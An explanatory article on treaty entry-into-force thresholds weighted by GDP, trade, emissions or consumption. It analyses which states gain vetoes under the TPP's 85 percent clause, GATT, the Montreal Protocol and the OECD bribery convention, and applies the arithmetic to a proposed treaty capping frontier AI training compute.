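# Entry into force by GDP share: the TPP's 85 percent condition and a treaty on frontier AI training runs

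## What is an entry-into-force threshold, and how can it be weighted?

An entry-into-force threshold is the condition a treaty sets for when it begins to bind the states that have agreed to it. Until that condition is met, even a state that has completed every formality has no duty to carry the treaty out. Most treaties require a simple count of states, such as forty or sixty. Some also weight the states, requiring that those that have joined together account for a set share of trade in a commodity, greenhouse gas emissions or economic output. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in 2016, used economic output. Under Article 30.5 in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, six of the twelve could eventually bring it into force without the rest, provided they accounted for at least 85 percent of the group's combined gross domestic product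 (GDP) in 2013.

Researchers have since drafted treaties that would limit the largest computations used to build AI, and any such treaty needs a threshold too. Could a condition weighted by GDP or computing power bring the treaty into force with the states that matter as parties? If computing power is the weight, which state, if any, should be credited with a data center that stands in one country, belongs to a company from another and serves customers in a third?

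### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, sets out the general rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text. In a small negotiation, every participating state must consent to it, while at an international conference a two-thirds vote is enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Governments then sign. A treaty can make signature alone binding, but if it requires ratification, signing only commits a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

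In treaty law, ratification is an act between states by which a state that has signed a treaty formally consents to be bound by it. People often use the word for a vote in a national parliament, though a government may never ratify a treaty that its parliament has approved. A state that did not sign can often consent to be bound by accession instead.

To ratify, a government normally deposits a document with the depositary, the state or organization that has custody of the treaty. For more than 500 multilateral treaties, this is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the International Labour Organization's training center (ITCILO), lists the depositary's duties as accepting the documents, checking that they meet the formal requirements, registering the treaty and notifying the parties. The depositary also counts ratifications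 toward the threshold and tells governments when the treaty has entered into force.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty is a "contracting State". It becomes a "party" only when the treaty is in force for it, and the threshold governs how long that takes.

Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or the negotiating states agree. Without such a provision or agreement, it enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. This default lets any one of them block the treaty simply by not consenting. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, the default had never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Drafters instead write their own condition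 for entry into force.

Under Article 24, a treaty's provisions on consent, entry into force and the depositary's functions apply from the day negotiators adopt the text, so the entry-into-force clause can determine when the rest of the treaty becomes binding. Most treaties add a delay of thirty days to twelve months after states meet the condition, which gives governments time to pass legislation and the depositary time to send notices. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime.

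### Counting, weighing and naming states

A count condition depends only on how many states have ratified. The number can be as low as two, as in the 1956 convention on slavery and similar practices, or as high as sixty, as in the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Each state counts the same, and unless every eligible state must ratify, no single state can keep the treaty from entering into force. Even so, the Vienna Convention took more than ten years to get the 35 ratifications it needed. A companion convention, on treaties that involve international organizations, opened for signature in 1986 and also requires 35 states. By October 2026, 34 had joined. A dozen international organizations had also joined, but they do not count toward the 35, and the convention is still not in force after forty years.

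A weighted condition depends on how much of something the ratifying states hold. The founding terms of the International Copper Study Group required acceptance by states with at least 80 percent of trade in copper, and those of the equivalent body for jute required 60 percent. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 was weighted by aid commitments instead, and governments responsible for 75 percent of the listed commitments had to join.

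A named-state condition specifies which states must ratify, either by listing them or by giving a rule that identifies them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. The annex lists the countries that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and that had nuclear reactors according to International Atomic Energy Agency figures.

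Drafters often combine two of these into a dual condition. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialized countries with at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A 1984 protocol on European air pollution needed nineteen ratifications, and the ratifying members' combined share of the United Nations budget had to exceed 40 percent. The TPP clause is also dual. The count prevents one or two very large states from bringing a treaty into force by themselves, and the weight prevents many small states from doing so. According to the United Nations handbook, such extra conditions are meant to include states with major interests, the main funders or those crucial to implementation from the outset, but they normally delay entry into force.

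A weighted condition also needs a base, meaning the group of states and the reference year used to calculate the total. The Kyoto Protocol defined its base precisely, using the emissions figures that the countries themselves had reported by the date of adoption. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required ratification by states representing two-thirds of "estimated global consumption" of the controlled chemicals in 1986, but did not define that phrase. The Secretary-General announced its entry into force only after the parties' own information had confirmed that they met the threshold. Which states the base includes matters just as much. Canada and the United States could join the 1984 air pollution protocol, but their ratifications did not count toward its threshold because both countries lay outside its European area.

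### When one state can block

The arithmetic is short. Write each state's weight as a share of the base, so that all the shares add up to 1, and call the threshold share *q*. States meet the condition when

sum of the ratifying states' shares ≥ *q*

Now suppose that one state with share *w* stays out and every other state ratifies. The others hold 1 − *w*. They fail if 1 − *w* < *q*, which is the same as saying

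*w* > 1 − *q*

At a threshold of 85 percent, any state with more than 15 percent of the base has a veto, because the condition cannot be met without that state.

The same test appears in weighted voting. In XYZ Homework's open textbook *Math in Society*, a voter has veto power if the total weight minus that voter's own weight falls below the quota. LibreTexts' *Weighted Voting* gives an example with a quota of 8 and three players of weight 6, 3 and 2. The two smaller players reach only 5 together, so the largest has a veto, but it still needs one of them to win. Blocking is easier in ratification than in a vote, because a government can stay out by leaving the treaty in a committee, without voting no or explaining why.

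Take four invented states, A, B, C and D, with 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent of the base.

At *q* = 55 percent, the veto line is 45 percent and only A is above it. The other three hold 50 percent together, so they cannot meet the threshold without A. A needs only one of them, and even D is enough, since 50 + 10 = 60. B has two and a half times the weight of D but is in the same position, because either can meet the threshold with A and neither can block entry into force alone.

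At *q* = 85 percent, the line for a veto drops to 15 percent, so A and B each have one. Together they hold 75 percent and need either C or D to reach the threshold. C holds exactly 15 percent and has no veto, because A, B and D add up to exactly 85 percent and the clause requires "at least" that much. If it required "more than 85 percent", C could block too. The Kyoto and TPP clauses use "at least", while the 1984 air pollution protocol uses "exceeds".

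States without a veto can still block the treaty together. At a threshold of 85 percent, C and D hold 25 percent between them, so the treaty can't enter into force if both stay out. If the drafters raised *q* above 90 percent, all four states would have a veto, and the treaty would require unanimity, as under Article 24, whatever weights it listed.

The choice of base can move a veto from one state to another even when the threshold share *q* stays the same. The table keeps the four states and changes only the base.

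| Base | Shares (percent) | Veto at *q* = 55 | Veto at *q* = 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four states, original year | A 50, B 25, C 15, D 10 | A | A, B |
| The same states, a later year | A 40, B 25, C 20, D 15 | none | A, B, C |
| A left out of the base | B 50, C 30, D 20 | B | B, C, D |
| A fifth state, E, added, as large as the other four together | E 50, A 25, B 12.5, C 7.5, D 5 | E | E, A |

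In the second row, the smaller economies have grown faster than A. As a result, A loses its veto at the lower threshold and C gains one at the higher threshold, even though the percentage in the clause hasn't changed. In the third row, A is outside the base, so B, C and D can bring the treaty into force among themselves while A, the largest state, remains free of it. That is awkward for a treaty meant to restrain its largest members. In the fourth row, B loses its veto only because the base includes more states.

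### How to measure a training run

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts them. It includes pretraining, the long first pass over huge amounts of text, and later rounds that teach the model to write code, solve problems or answer helpfully. A frontier training run is at or near the limit of what any developer has done so far.

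Drafters who want to limit such runs usually measure them in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, argues that AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more computation. Computation is much easier to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that inspectors can look for.

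The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times their speed, times how long they work. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² operations (FLOP) in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Actual runs take longer because chips rarely work at their rated speed.

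Frontier training runs are far above those lines. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

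However, FLOP measures how much computation a training run uses, and developers keep getting better results from the same amount. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN considers this bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring computation, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to do something dangerous. The worry is fair, although 10²⁶ is still a hundred times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Some developers are considering other measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text, and concedes that it has its own drawbacks. By definition, pretraining loss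 leaves out the effect of any training that comes after pretraining.

A treaty that weighted its members by computing power would need to measure their computing capacity, rather than the amount of computation, which is what a limit on training runs restricts. The common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100 chip. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of chip shipments, converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

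The conversion relies on chips' specifications, which can differ from their real performance. It also depends on the type of arithmetic. Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit operations, but a treaty could equally use the 16-bit figure given above. The choice makes little difference for most chips, but for some it changes the ratio, and therefore the share of any state that owns many of them. A state close to the 1 − *q* line could gain or lose a veto as a result.

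## How did the TPP's 85 percent GDP condition work, and what did it do?

The twelve countries that signed the TPP in Auckland on 4 February 2016 had a combined GDP of about $28 trillion, or 36 percent of the world's. That estimate comes from the *Trans-Pacific Partnership National Interest Analysis* (2016), in which New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) set out the case for joining. The United States produced about three-fifths of the total, and Brunei less than a thousandth. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, Brunei could have held up the agreement as easily as the United States. Article 30.5 left only two of the twelve signatories with that power.

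### Article 30.5, paragraph by paragraph

A country counted toward entry into force once it had notified New Zealand, the depositary, in writing that it had completed its "applicable legal procedures", the TPP's term for ratification.

Under paragraph 1, the agreement would enter into force 60 days after all twelve original signatories gave notice, regardless of their GDPs.

Paragraph 2 applied if any of them had still not given notice two years after signature. The agreement would then take effect 60 days after the end of the two years, provided that at least six signatories with 85 percent of the combined 2013 GDP had given notice in time. The two years ran out on 4 February 2018, so the earliest possible start by this route was in early April 2018. Even if eleven countries had given notice within a year, they would have had to wait for the twelfth until the two years were up.

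Paragraph 3 applied the same test with no deadline. If the test had not been met by the second anniversary, the agreement would enter into force 60 days after six signatories with 85 percent of the signatories' combined GDP had given notice. In principle, the original TPP could therefore still enter into force.

Under paragraphs 4 and 5, an original signatory that ratified after the agreement had started under paragraph 2 or 3 did not become a party automatically. It had to notify the existing parties, and the TPP Commission, the joint body of the parties' governments, then had 30 days to decide whether to let it in. If the Commission said yes, the agreement would take effect for that country 30 days later, unless the two sides chose another date. The negotiators set no criteria for the decision. *TPP Could Subject Parties To Implementation Review Before Entry Into Force*, an article in the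 US trade policy newsletter Inside Trade, described this as a possible review of how well latecomers had carried out their promises. A government that waited therefore risked having to ask permission later, possibly from countries that wanted something more from it.

A footnote in *Chapter 30 Final Provisions*, as published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, calls for GDP to be measured with "data of the International Monetary Fund using current prices (U.S. dollars)". This means converting each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, without adjusting for the lower cost of living in poorer countries. The negotiators did not specify which edition of the figures to use, although the IMF regularly revises them.

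### The Japanese proposal

Japan proposed the condition. Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported that in August 2015, about seven weeks before the talks concluded, the TPP countries were moving toward consensus on the plan, under which six countries with 85 percent of the region's economic activity could bring the agreement into force. The plan gave them two years from the end of the negotiations, while the final text counts from signature. The article also noted that the six would have to include the United States and Japan, so it was public knowledge well before anyone signed that either country could block the agreement.

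There is much less on record about why Japan chose 85 percent, but the arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Japan held between 16 and 18 percent of the combined GDP, depending on the year, so it would have a veto only if the threshold was above roughly 83 percent. Canada, the next largest economy, held a little over 6 percent and would have gained a veto at about 94 percent. Any threshold between those two figures would have given vetoes to only the United States and Japan. At 80 percent, only the United States would have had one.

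It seems likely, then, that Japan wanted to ensure that the agreement could not start without its consent, or bind it before the United States had joined. Japan had reason to be careful, since it had no trade agreement with the United States and under the TPP would cut its beef tariff from 38.5 to 9 percent over sixteen years. The plan probably appealed to the other governments because one slow or hostile legislature in a smaller country could no longer hold up the rest. Both motives are inferences from what the clause did, since the newsletter's sources described the plan but not the reasons for it.

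### Twelve shares and two vetoes

The table below uses IMF figures for 2014, the year after the treaty's base year, as compiled in the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) Countries*. The last column gives the other eleven signatories' combined share of GDP, so a figure below 85 means that country had a veto.

| Signatory | GDP, 2014 ($ billion) | Share (percent) | The other eleven (percent) |
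|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17,419 | 62.1 | 37.9 |
| Japan | 4,616 | 16.5 | 83.5 |
| Canada | 1,789 | 6.4 | 93.6 |
| Australia | 1,444 | 5.1 | 94.9 |
| Mexico | 1,283 | 4.6 | 95.4 |
| Malaysia | 327 | 1.2 | 98.8 |
| Singapore | 308 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| Chile | 258 | 0.9 | 99.1 |
| Peru | 203 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| New Zealand | 198 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Viet Nam | 186 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Brunei | 15 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

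*TPP 批准までの見通し* ("The outlook for TPP ratification"), an article for Japan's trade promotion agency (Nakamizo, 2016), gives slightly different shares of 60.25 percent for the United States and 17.79 percent for Japan. On either set of figures, both countries are above 15 percent and no other country is close.

The United States and Japan could not bring the agreement into force alone. Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, the research arm of a Japanese insurer, used 2014 data to estimate their share of the signatories' combined GDP at 78.5 percent, and noted that they would need Canada and at least one other country to pass 85 percent. Adding only Canada would bring the total to 84.9 percent.

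The US veto was secure under any plausible way of measuring GDP, but Japan's was less so. Japan's share exceeded the veto threshold by 2.8 percentage points on Nakamizo's figures and by only 1.5 points on 2014 figures. Its GDP in dollars fell by more than a quarter between 2012 and 2015 as the yen weakened. By fixing the base year at 2013, the negotiators protected Japan's veto from further swings in the exchange rate.

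The United States and Japan would both have kept their vetoes if GDP had been adjusted for the cost of living. Multiplying the Congressional Research Service's adjusted figures for GDP per person by population gives the United States about 59 percent of the total and Japan about 16 percent. Mexico would have overtaken Canada as the third-largest economy, and Viet Nam's share would have more than doubled, to 1.7 percent.

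The condition did not specify which edition of the GDP data to use, and this could have caused more trouble. In April 2015 the IMF put Japan's 2014 GDP at $4.62 trillion, but its October 2026 figure for the same year is $4.99 trillion. Replacing only that entry in the table would lift the joint share of the United States, Japan and Canada from 84.9 to 85.1 percent, enough to pass. The change would not have affected the outcome, because three countries were too few to meet the count condition. But a drafter who wants a precise threshold should specify the edition of the data as well as the year.

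None of the remaining ten countries could block the agreement alone, but some could together. Canada, Australia and Mexico held 16.1 percent of the signatories' combined GDP, so if all three had stayed out, the agreement could not have started even if everyone else had ratified. Any two of the three would have needed other countries to stay out too. Canada and Australia, for example, held 11.5 percent, and adding Malaysia, Singapore, Chile and Peru would have taken them past 15 percent.

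### What the count of six added

The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia held 90 percent of the combined GDP, enough to meet the 85 percent condition. Without a separate condition on the number of countries, those four could have brought into force an agreement meant to cover developing economies on both sides of the Pacific.

The requirement for six signatories prevented that. It also gave the smaller countries some leverage that their GDP did not. Schott (2018), in *TPP Origins and Outcomes*, counts seven of the twelve with economies under $300 billion, using slightly later data than the table. Together the seven smallest held only 5.3 percent of the group's GDP, too little to block entry into force under the 85 percent condition. But if all seven had stayed out, only five signatories would have been left, so the five largest economies needed at least one of them to reach six.

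If the United States, Japan and Canada had ratified, any three of the other nine signatories could have met both conditions by ratifying too, and Brunei would have counted as much as Australia. The small countries still had little leverage, because all seven would have had to hold out together to block the treaty. Any one of them could have ended the block by ratifying, and would have had good reason to, since a country that joined late needed the Commission's approval.

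### The United States leaves

The agreement was in trouble in Washington from the start. President Obama wanted Congress to approve it before he left office, but both candidates to succeed him, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, had come out against it during the primaries. In the September 2016 issue of the agency's magazine, Nakamizo thought Congress was most likely to approve it in the short session between the November election and the end of the year, but Congress did not.

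On 20 January 2017, the day President Trump took office, Japan notified New Zealand that it had completed its procedures. Trump ordered the US withdrawal three days later, according to *2016 Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement*, a treaty record kept by the Centre for International Law (CIL) in Singapore. MFAT's *Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement (TPP)* records that on 30 January the United States wrote to New Zealand that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations arising from its signature, which released it even from the limited duty that comes with signing.

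New Zealand ratified on 11 May 2017, more than three months after that letter. By then the agreement could no longer enter into force. The eleven remaining signatories accounted for 37.9 percent of the original signatories' combined GDP on the 2014 figures, or 39.75 percent using Nakamizo's figure for the US share. Even if all eleven had ratified, they would have been less than halfway to the threshold.

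MFAT notes in New Zealand's treaty register that the TPP still needs four more signatories to ratify, including the United States. Four is the minimum needed to meet the required number of ratifications. The group would also have to include at least one of Canada, Australia or Mexico, because the remaining small economies do not have enough combined GDP to make up the rest of the 85 percent.

A somewhat lower threshold would not have allowed the TPP to enter into force without the United States. The US share of the signatories' combined GDP was at least 60 percent, so any threshold above 40 percent would have given it a veto. That includes the 55 percent used in the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force even though the United States refused to join. To protect the TPP from a US exit, the negotiators would have needed a threshold so low that the United States could meet the GDP condition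 by itself.

A new member could not make up for the missing GDP either. South Korea, for instance, had shown interest in joining and had a GDP of about $1.4 trillion in 2014, but the clause counted only the original signatories. The signatories also could not amend the clause, because the article on amendments allowed "the Parties" to change the agreement, and a treaty that has not entered into force has no parties.

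In May 2017 ministers from the eleven countries reaffirmed the value of the TPP and agreed to look for ways to bring it into force. Nine of the eleven had not yet ratified it, and *Trans-Pacific Partnership*, a 2017 paper on the parliamentary steps involved, found them at various stages of their domestic procedures. The eleven countries chose to write a new treaty based on the old text.

### Six out of eleven

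The eleven remaining countries finished negotiating the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) on 23 January 2018 and signed it in Santiago on 8 March. The CPTPP incorporates most of the TPP by reference and suspends a number of provisions until the parties agree to revive them. Its Article 3 replaces the TPP's Article 30.5 and drops the GDP condition. Under the new rule, the agreement entered into force 60 days after at least six signatories, or at least half of them, had ratified it, whichever number was smaller.

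With eleven signatories, both options require six ratifications, because half of eleven is five and a half. The percentage option would have mattered only if some governments had refused to sign at the last moment. The eleven had already lost the United States, and they wrote a condition that would require fewer ratifications if the group shrank further. With eight signatories, for example, four would have been enough.

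They also dropped the Commission's control over late ratification, so a signatory that ratifies after the CPTPP has entered into force becomes a party 60 days after giving notice, without needing the other parties' approval.

The table gives the 2018 ratification dates from the depositary's page, MFAT's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. The last column is a running total of the countries' shares of the eleven's combined GDP, using the same 2014 figures as before.

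| Signatory | Ratified in 2018 | In force | Running share of the eleven's GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 28 June | 30 December 2018 | 12.1 |
| Japan | 6 July | 30 December 2018 | 55.5 |
| Singapore | 19 July | 30 December 2018 | 58.4 |
| Canada | 26 October | 30 December 2018 | 75.2 |
| New Zealand | 26 October | 30 December 2018 | 77.1 |
| Australia | 31 October | 30 December 2018 | 90.7 |
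| Viet Nam | 15 November | 14 January 2019 | 92.4 |

CIL's *2018 Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* gives dates that differ by a few days for Canada, New Zealand and Viet Nam, but it agrees on the date for Australia, the sixth country to ratify. Australia's ratification started what New Zealand's trade minister called "the 60 day countdown" (Siripurapu 2018, *TPP-11 to take effect by year's end after six countries complete ratification*).

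Governments had been aiming for 1 January 2019. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *CPTPP moving to entry into force for the UK*, several of them wanted to be among the first six, and some moved faster than expected, so the agreement took effect two days early. It is hard to know how much the new condition contributed to this haste, because Japan and New Zealand had already taken the original agreement through their domestic procedures, and the country most likely to refuse had left.

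Removing GDP from the condition may not have changed the starting date. If the eleven remaining countries had kept the 85 percent test and recalculated it without the United States, the first five to ratify would have reached only 77 percent, and Australia's ratification would have met the threshold on the same day that it met the actual condition. But the GDP test would have given vetoes to Japan, with 43 percent of the smaller total, and Canada, with 17 percent. Neither had a veto under the rule that counted ratifications.

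The last four signatories ratified much later: Peru in 2021, Malaysia and Chile in 2022, and Brunei in May 2023. If the agreement had required all eleven to ratify, it would have entered into force more than four years later than it did.

When the United Kingdom joined, the members returned to a two-stage clause like the TPP's, but without the GDP condition. For the first fifteen months after signature in July 2023, the accession protocol could enter into force only if the United Kingdom and all eleven members ratified it. After that, ratification by the United Kingdom and any six members was enough. By 16 October 2024, when the fifteen months ended, seven members had ratified and Australia, Brunei, Canada and Mexico had not. The protocol entered into force 60 days later, on 15 December. Paragraph 2 of the TPP article would have worked in much the same way if the United States had ratified.

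### Did the clause fail?

It is easy to argue that the 85 percent condition blocked the TPP, since eleven countries still wanted an agreement and the United States alone stopped them from using the one they had signed. The clause prevented a small economy such as Peru or Brunei from holding up the treaty, but the political risk turned out to be in the largest economy, and the clause gave the others no protection against its veto.

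The delay was shorter than it looks, however. Unless all twelve countries had ratified, the original agreement could not have started before April 2018, and its replacement started that December, less than nine months later. The remaining eleven could replace it this quickly because they had a finished text to reuse and would benefit from lower tariffs among themselves even without the United States. A group whose project made no sense without its largest member would have had no reason to revive its agreement.

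The other reading is that the clause worked as intended. Governments had made concessions to get into the US market, and the 85 percent condition meant they would not have to deliver them if the United States stayed out. Some evidence supports the existence of such a bargain. MFAT describes a trade agreement with the United States as one of New Zealand's top trade policy goals for many years. *United States and Eleven Other Nations Conclude Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2016), a note published by the American Society of International Law, reports that some governments refused to negotiate parts of the deal until they were satisfied that Congress could not reopen it. When the eleven other countries were free to choose, they suspended parts of the text instead of adopting all of it.

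Still, this reading fits some countries better than others. Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Singapore already had trade agreements with the United States, so new access to its market mattered most to Japan, Malaysia, Viet Nam, New Zealand and Brunei. Yet even for New Zealand, MFAT expected exporters to save NZ$274 million a year in tariffs once all the cuts had taken effect, with NZ$207 million of that from Japan and only NZ$52 million from the United States. That may help explain why New Zealand ratified after the United States withdrew.

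The 85 percent condition spared Japan a real but limited risk of being bound to an agreement without the United States, and it gave the other ten remaining signatories very little protection that they did not already have. When the United States withdrew, Japan was the only country that had ratified, so the other ten could protect themselves by not ratifying. If the TPP had instead required ratification by any six signatories, with no share of GDP, it would have bound Japan only if five more governments had ratified knowing that the United States had withdrawn. Japan could then have left on six months' notice.

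The protection probably mattered more before the US withdrawal than after it. Japan's government could complete ratification while the outcome in Washington was still uncertain, knowing that its concessions would not take effect unless the United States ratified too. In that sense, the second reading better describes what the clause was meant to do. But Japan's ratification did nothing to bring the United States in. American objections were to the content of the deal, and the power to keep it from taking effect gave the new administration no reason to drop them.

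## How have triggers weighted by emissions, trade or exports performed?

The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules for postwar trade, also used an 85 percent threshold. It required ratification by states with 85 percent of the group's external trade. As with the TPP, two countries each had a veto, and GATT never met the condition. Four later treaties weighted their members by consumption of chemicals, exports or greenhouse gas emissions, and all four entered into force, the quickest in less than eleven months and the slowest in more than seven years.

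### GATT and 85 percent of trade

Under GATT's Article XXVI, the agreement would enter into force once governments with 85 percent of the trade listed in an annex had ratified ("accepted") it, with no minimum number of governments. The annex printed every government's share, so there was no doubt about which edition of the data to use, a question the TPP left open.

The original annex, reproduced in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive, gives the United Kingdom 25.7 percent and the United States 25.2 percent, each well above the 15 percent needed for a veto. The next largest figure was 10.9 percent, for Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands combined. India and Pakistan, which had become separate states that August, had a single figure to divide between them.

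In 1955 governments agreed on new shares based on trade from 1949 to 1953. The WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration* lists them in two columns, one with Japan and one without, because Japan was about to join. In both columns the United States and the United Kingdom each held about 20 percent, so each could still block entry into force on its own.

The vetoes made no difference, because hardly anyone else ratified. Liberia ratified in 1950 and withdrew in 1953. Haiti, whose share in the updated annex was 0.1 percent, ratified in 1952 and was still the only member to have done so four decades later.

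Governments had found a way to use GATT without ratifying it. Eight of them signed a protocol to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948, and later members joined on similar terms. They had to follow Part II, which holds many of GATT's general rules, only as far as their existing laws allowed. According to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, the drafters expected this to last a short time, until the charter of a planned International Trade Organization replaced GATT, but that organization never came into being.

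GATT's members tried several times to make the agreement permanent. In 1955 they decided that a government could ratify and still keep its exemption for old laws. The Executive Secretary's note *Definitive Application of the GATT* (GATT, 1965) records that no government had done so by September 1958 and calls the situation "anomalous". The European Economic Community raised the matter again in 1977. A British diplomatic record signed by Bottomley shows that Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Hungary backed the idea, while the United States supported it with reservations because of its existing legislation. The original GATT was still provisional when the World Trade Organization began work in 1995.

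This failure is little evidence for or against a threshold of 85 percent, because ratifications reached 0.1 percent of the base and a threshold of 10 percent would have failed too. The burden of changing old laws explains only part of the failure, since governments did not ratify even when they could keep those laws. They already had the tariff cuts and the rules, and ratification offered them very little more.

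### The ozone treaty's two-thirds

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and firefighting. Its negotiators argued about the entry-into-force condition until the final days. The *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated in July, provisionally required nine ratifications and 60 percent of 1986 production. Under that text, only a country with more than 40 percent of production could have blocked entry into force alone.

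In September the United States proposed a much stricter test. It would have given a veto to any country making at least 10 percent of the world's CFCs, a group that included Japan and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. That amounts to a threshold of about 90 percent. American officials did not want their companies to face competitors outside the treaty. One official at the Environmental Protection Agency expected every major country to join anyway and called the veto more symbolic than real. Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several Scandinavian countries opposed the proposal, and the head of New Zealand's delegation compared it to basing votes at the International Whaling Commission "on the size of your catch". The Soviet Union supported it.

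The final text, in UNEP's *Article 16*, set the threshold at two-thirds of 1986 world consumption and added a requirement for eleven ratifications by states or regional organizations. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so the negotiators had moved the weight from the countries that made the chemicals to those that used them. The protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 or, if the conditions had not been met by then, ninety days after they were.

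Under a two-thirds threshold, a country needs more than 33.3 percent of the base to hold a veto. Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, a State Department memorandum, put the United States at about 30 percent of world consumption and the European Community at about another 30. Neither had enough for a veto, yet the memorandum called ratification by both "in effect a prerequisite". This was because the base covered the whole world, including countries that had not signed and might never do so. Without the United States, the others held about 70 percent, only three or four points above the threshold. Nearly every other consumer of CFCs would have had to ratify, and India had not even attended the conference.

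A worldwide base also requires figures from countries outside the treaty, and the lawyers who worked on the July draft had warned that those countries might not supply them. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) says that 70 countries and the EEC reported their consumption and that UNEP estimated the rest. UNEP sent each remaining government its estimate and said that it would treat the figure as correct unless the government objected by 30 August 1988. The reported and estimated figures came to about 1.14 million tonnes in total.

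By mid-December 1988, fifteen countries had ratified, accounting for more than half of world consumption but less than two-thirds. On 16 December eight European countries and the EEC ratified together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*, and this met the two-thirds requirement. By the end of the month the ratifying states accounted for 83 percent of consumption, and the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed.

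The treaty required industrialized countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1999. An industry group quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* expected this to cost the United States at least $1 billion by the end of the century, a modest sum for an economy of that size. Countries that stayed out would lose export markets, because the parties would stop importing the chemicals from them within a year of entry into force. A reluctant government would have gained little by delaying the treaty, because, as Sofaer and Negroponte explain, a late start would have postponed the freeze but not the deadlines for the later cuts.

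### Two treaties from December 1997

Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, on 11 December 1997. Six days later, governments signed the anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy economies. To enter into force, each treaty needed a minimum number of ratifications and a minimum share of a weighted total (emissions for Kyoto, exports for the bribery convention). The United States had the largest share in both. The bribery convention took effect in fourteen months and the Kyoto Protocol in a little over seven years.

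The Anti-Bribery Convention requires its parties to make it a crime to bribe foreign public officials in international business. Under Article 15, it could enter into force only after ratification by at least five of the ten signatories with the largest exports, and those ratifying had to account for at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports. An annex listed each share, based on average exports from 1990 to 1996. The United States had 19.7 percent, Germany 17.5, Japan 14.6, France 9.5 and the United Kingdom 8.3, followed by Italy, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands, and Belgium and Luxembourg counted together.

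A veto required more than 40 percent, about twice the American share. The United States and Germany could not have blocked the convention together, but they could have done so with any one of the other eight countries on the list. Small exporters mattered only if they were among the ten, so ratification by a country outside the list did not bring entry into force any closer.

Article 15 also allowed any two signatories that had ratified the convention to bring it into force between themselves, by declaring that they were ready to do so, if it had not entered into force by the end of 1998. After that date, no group of large exporters could have stopped the others from going ahead.

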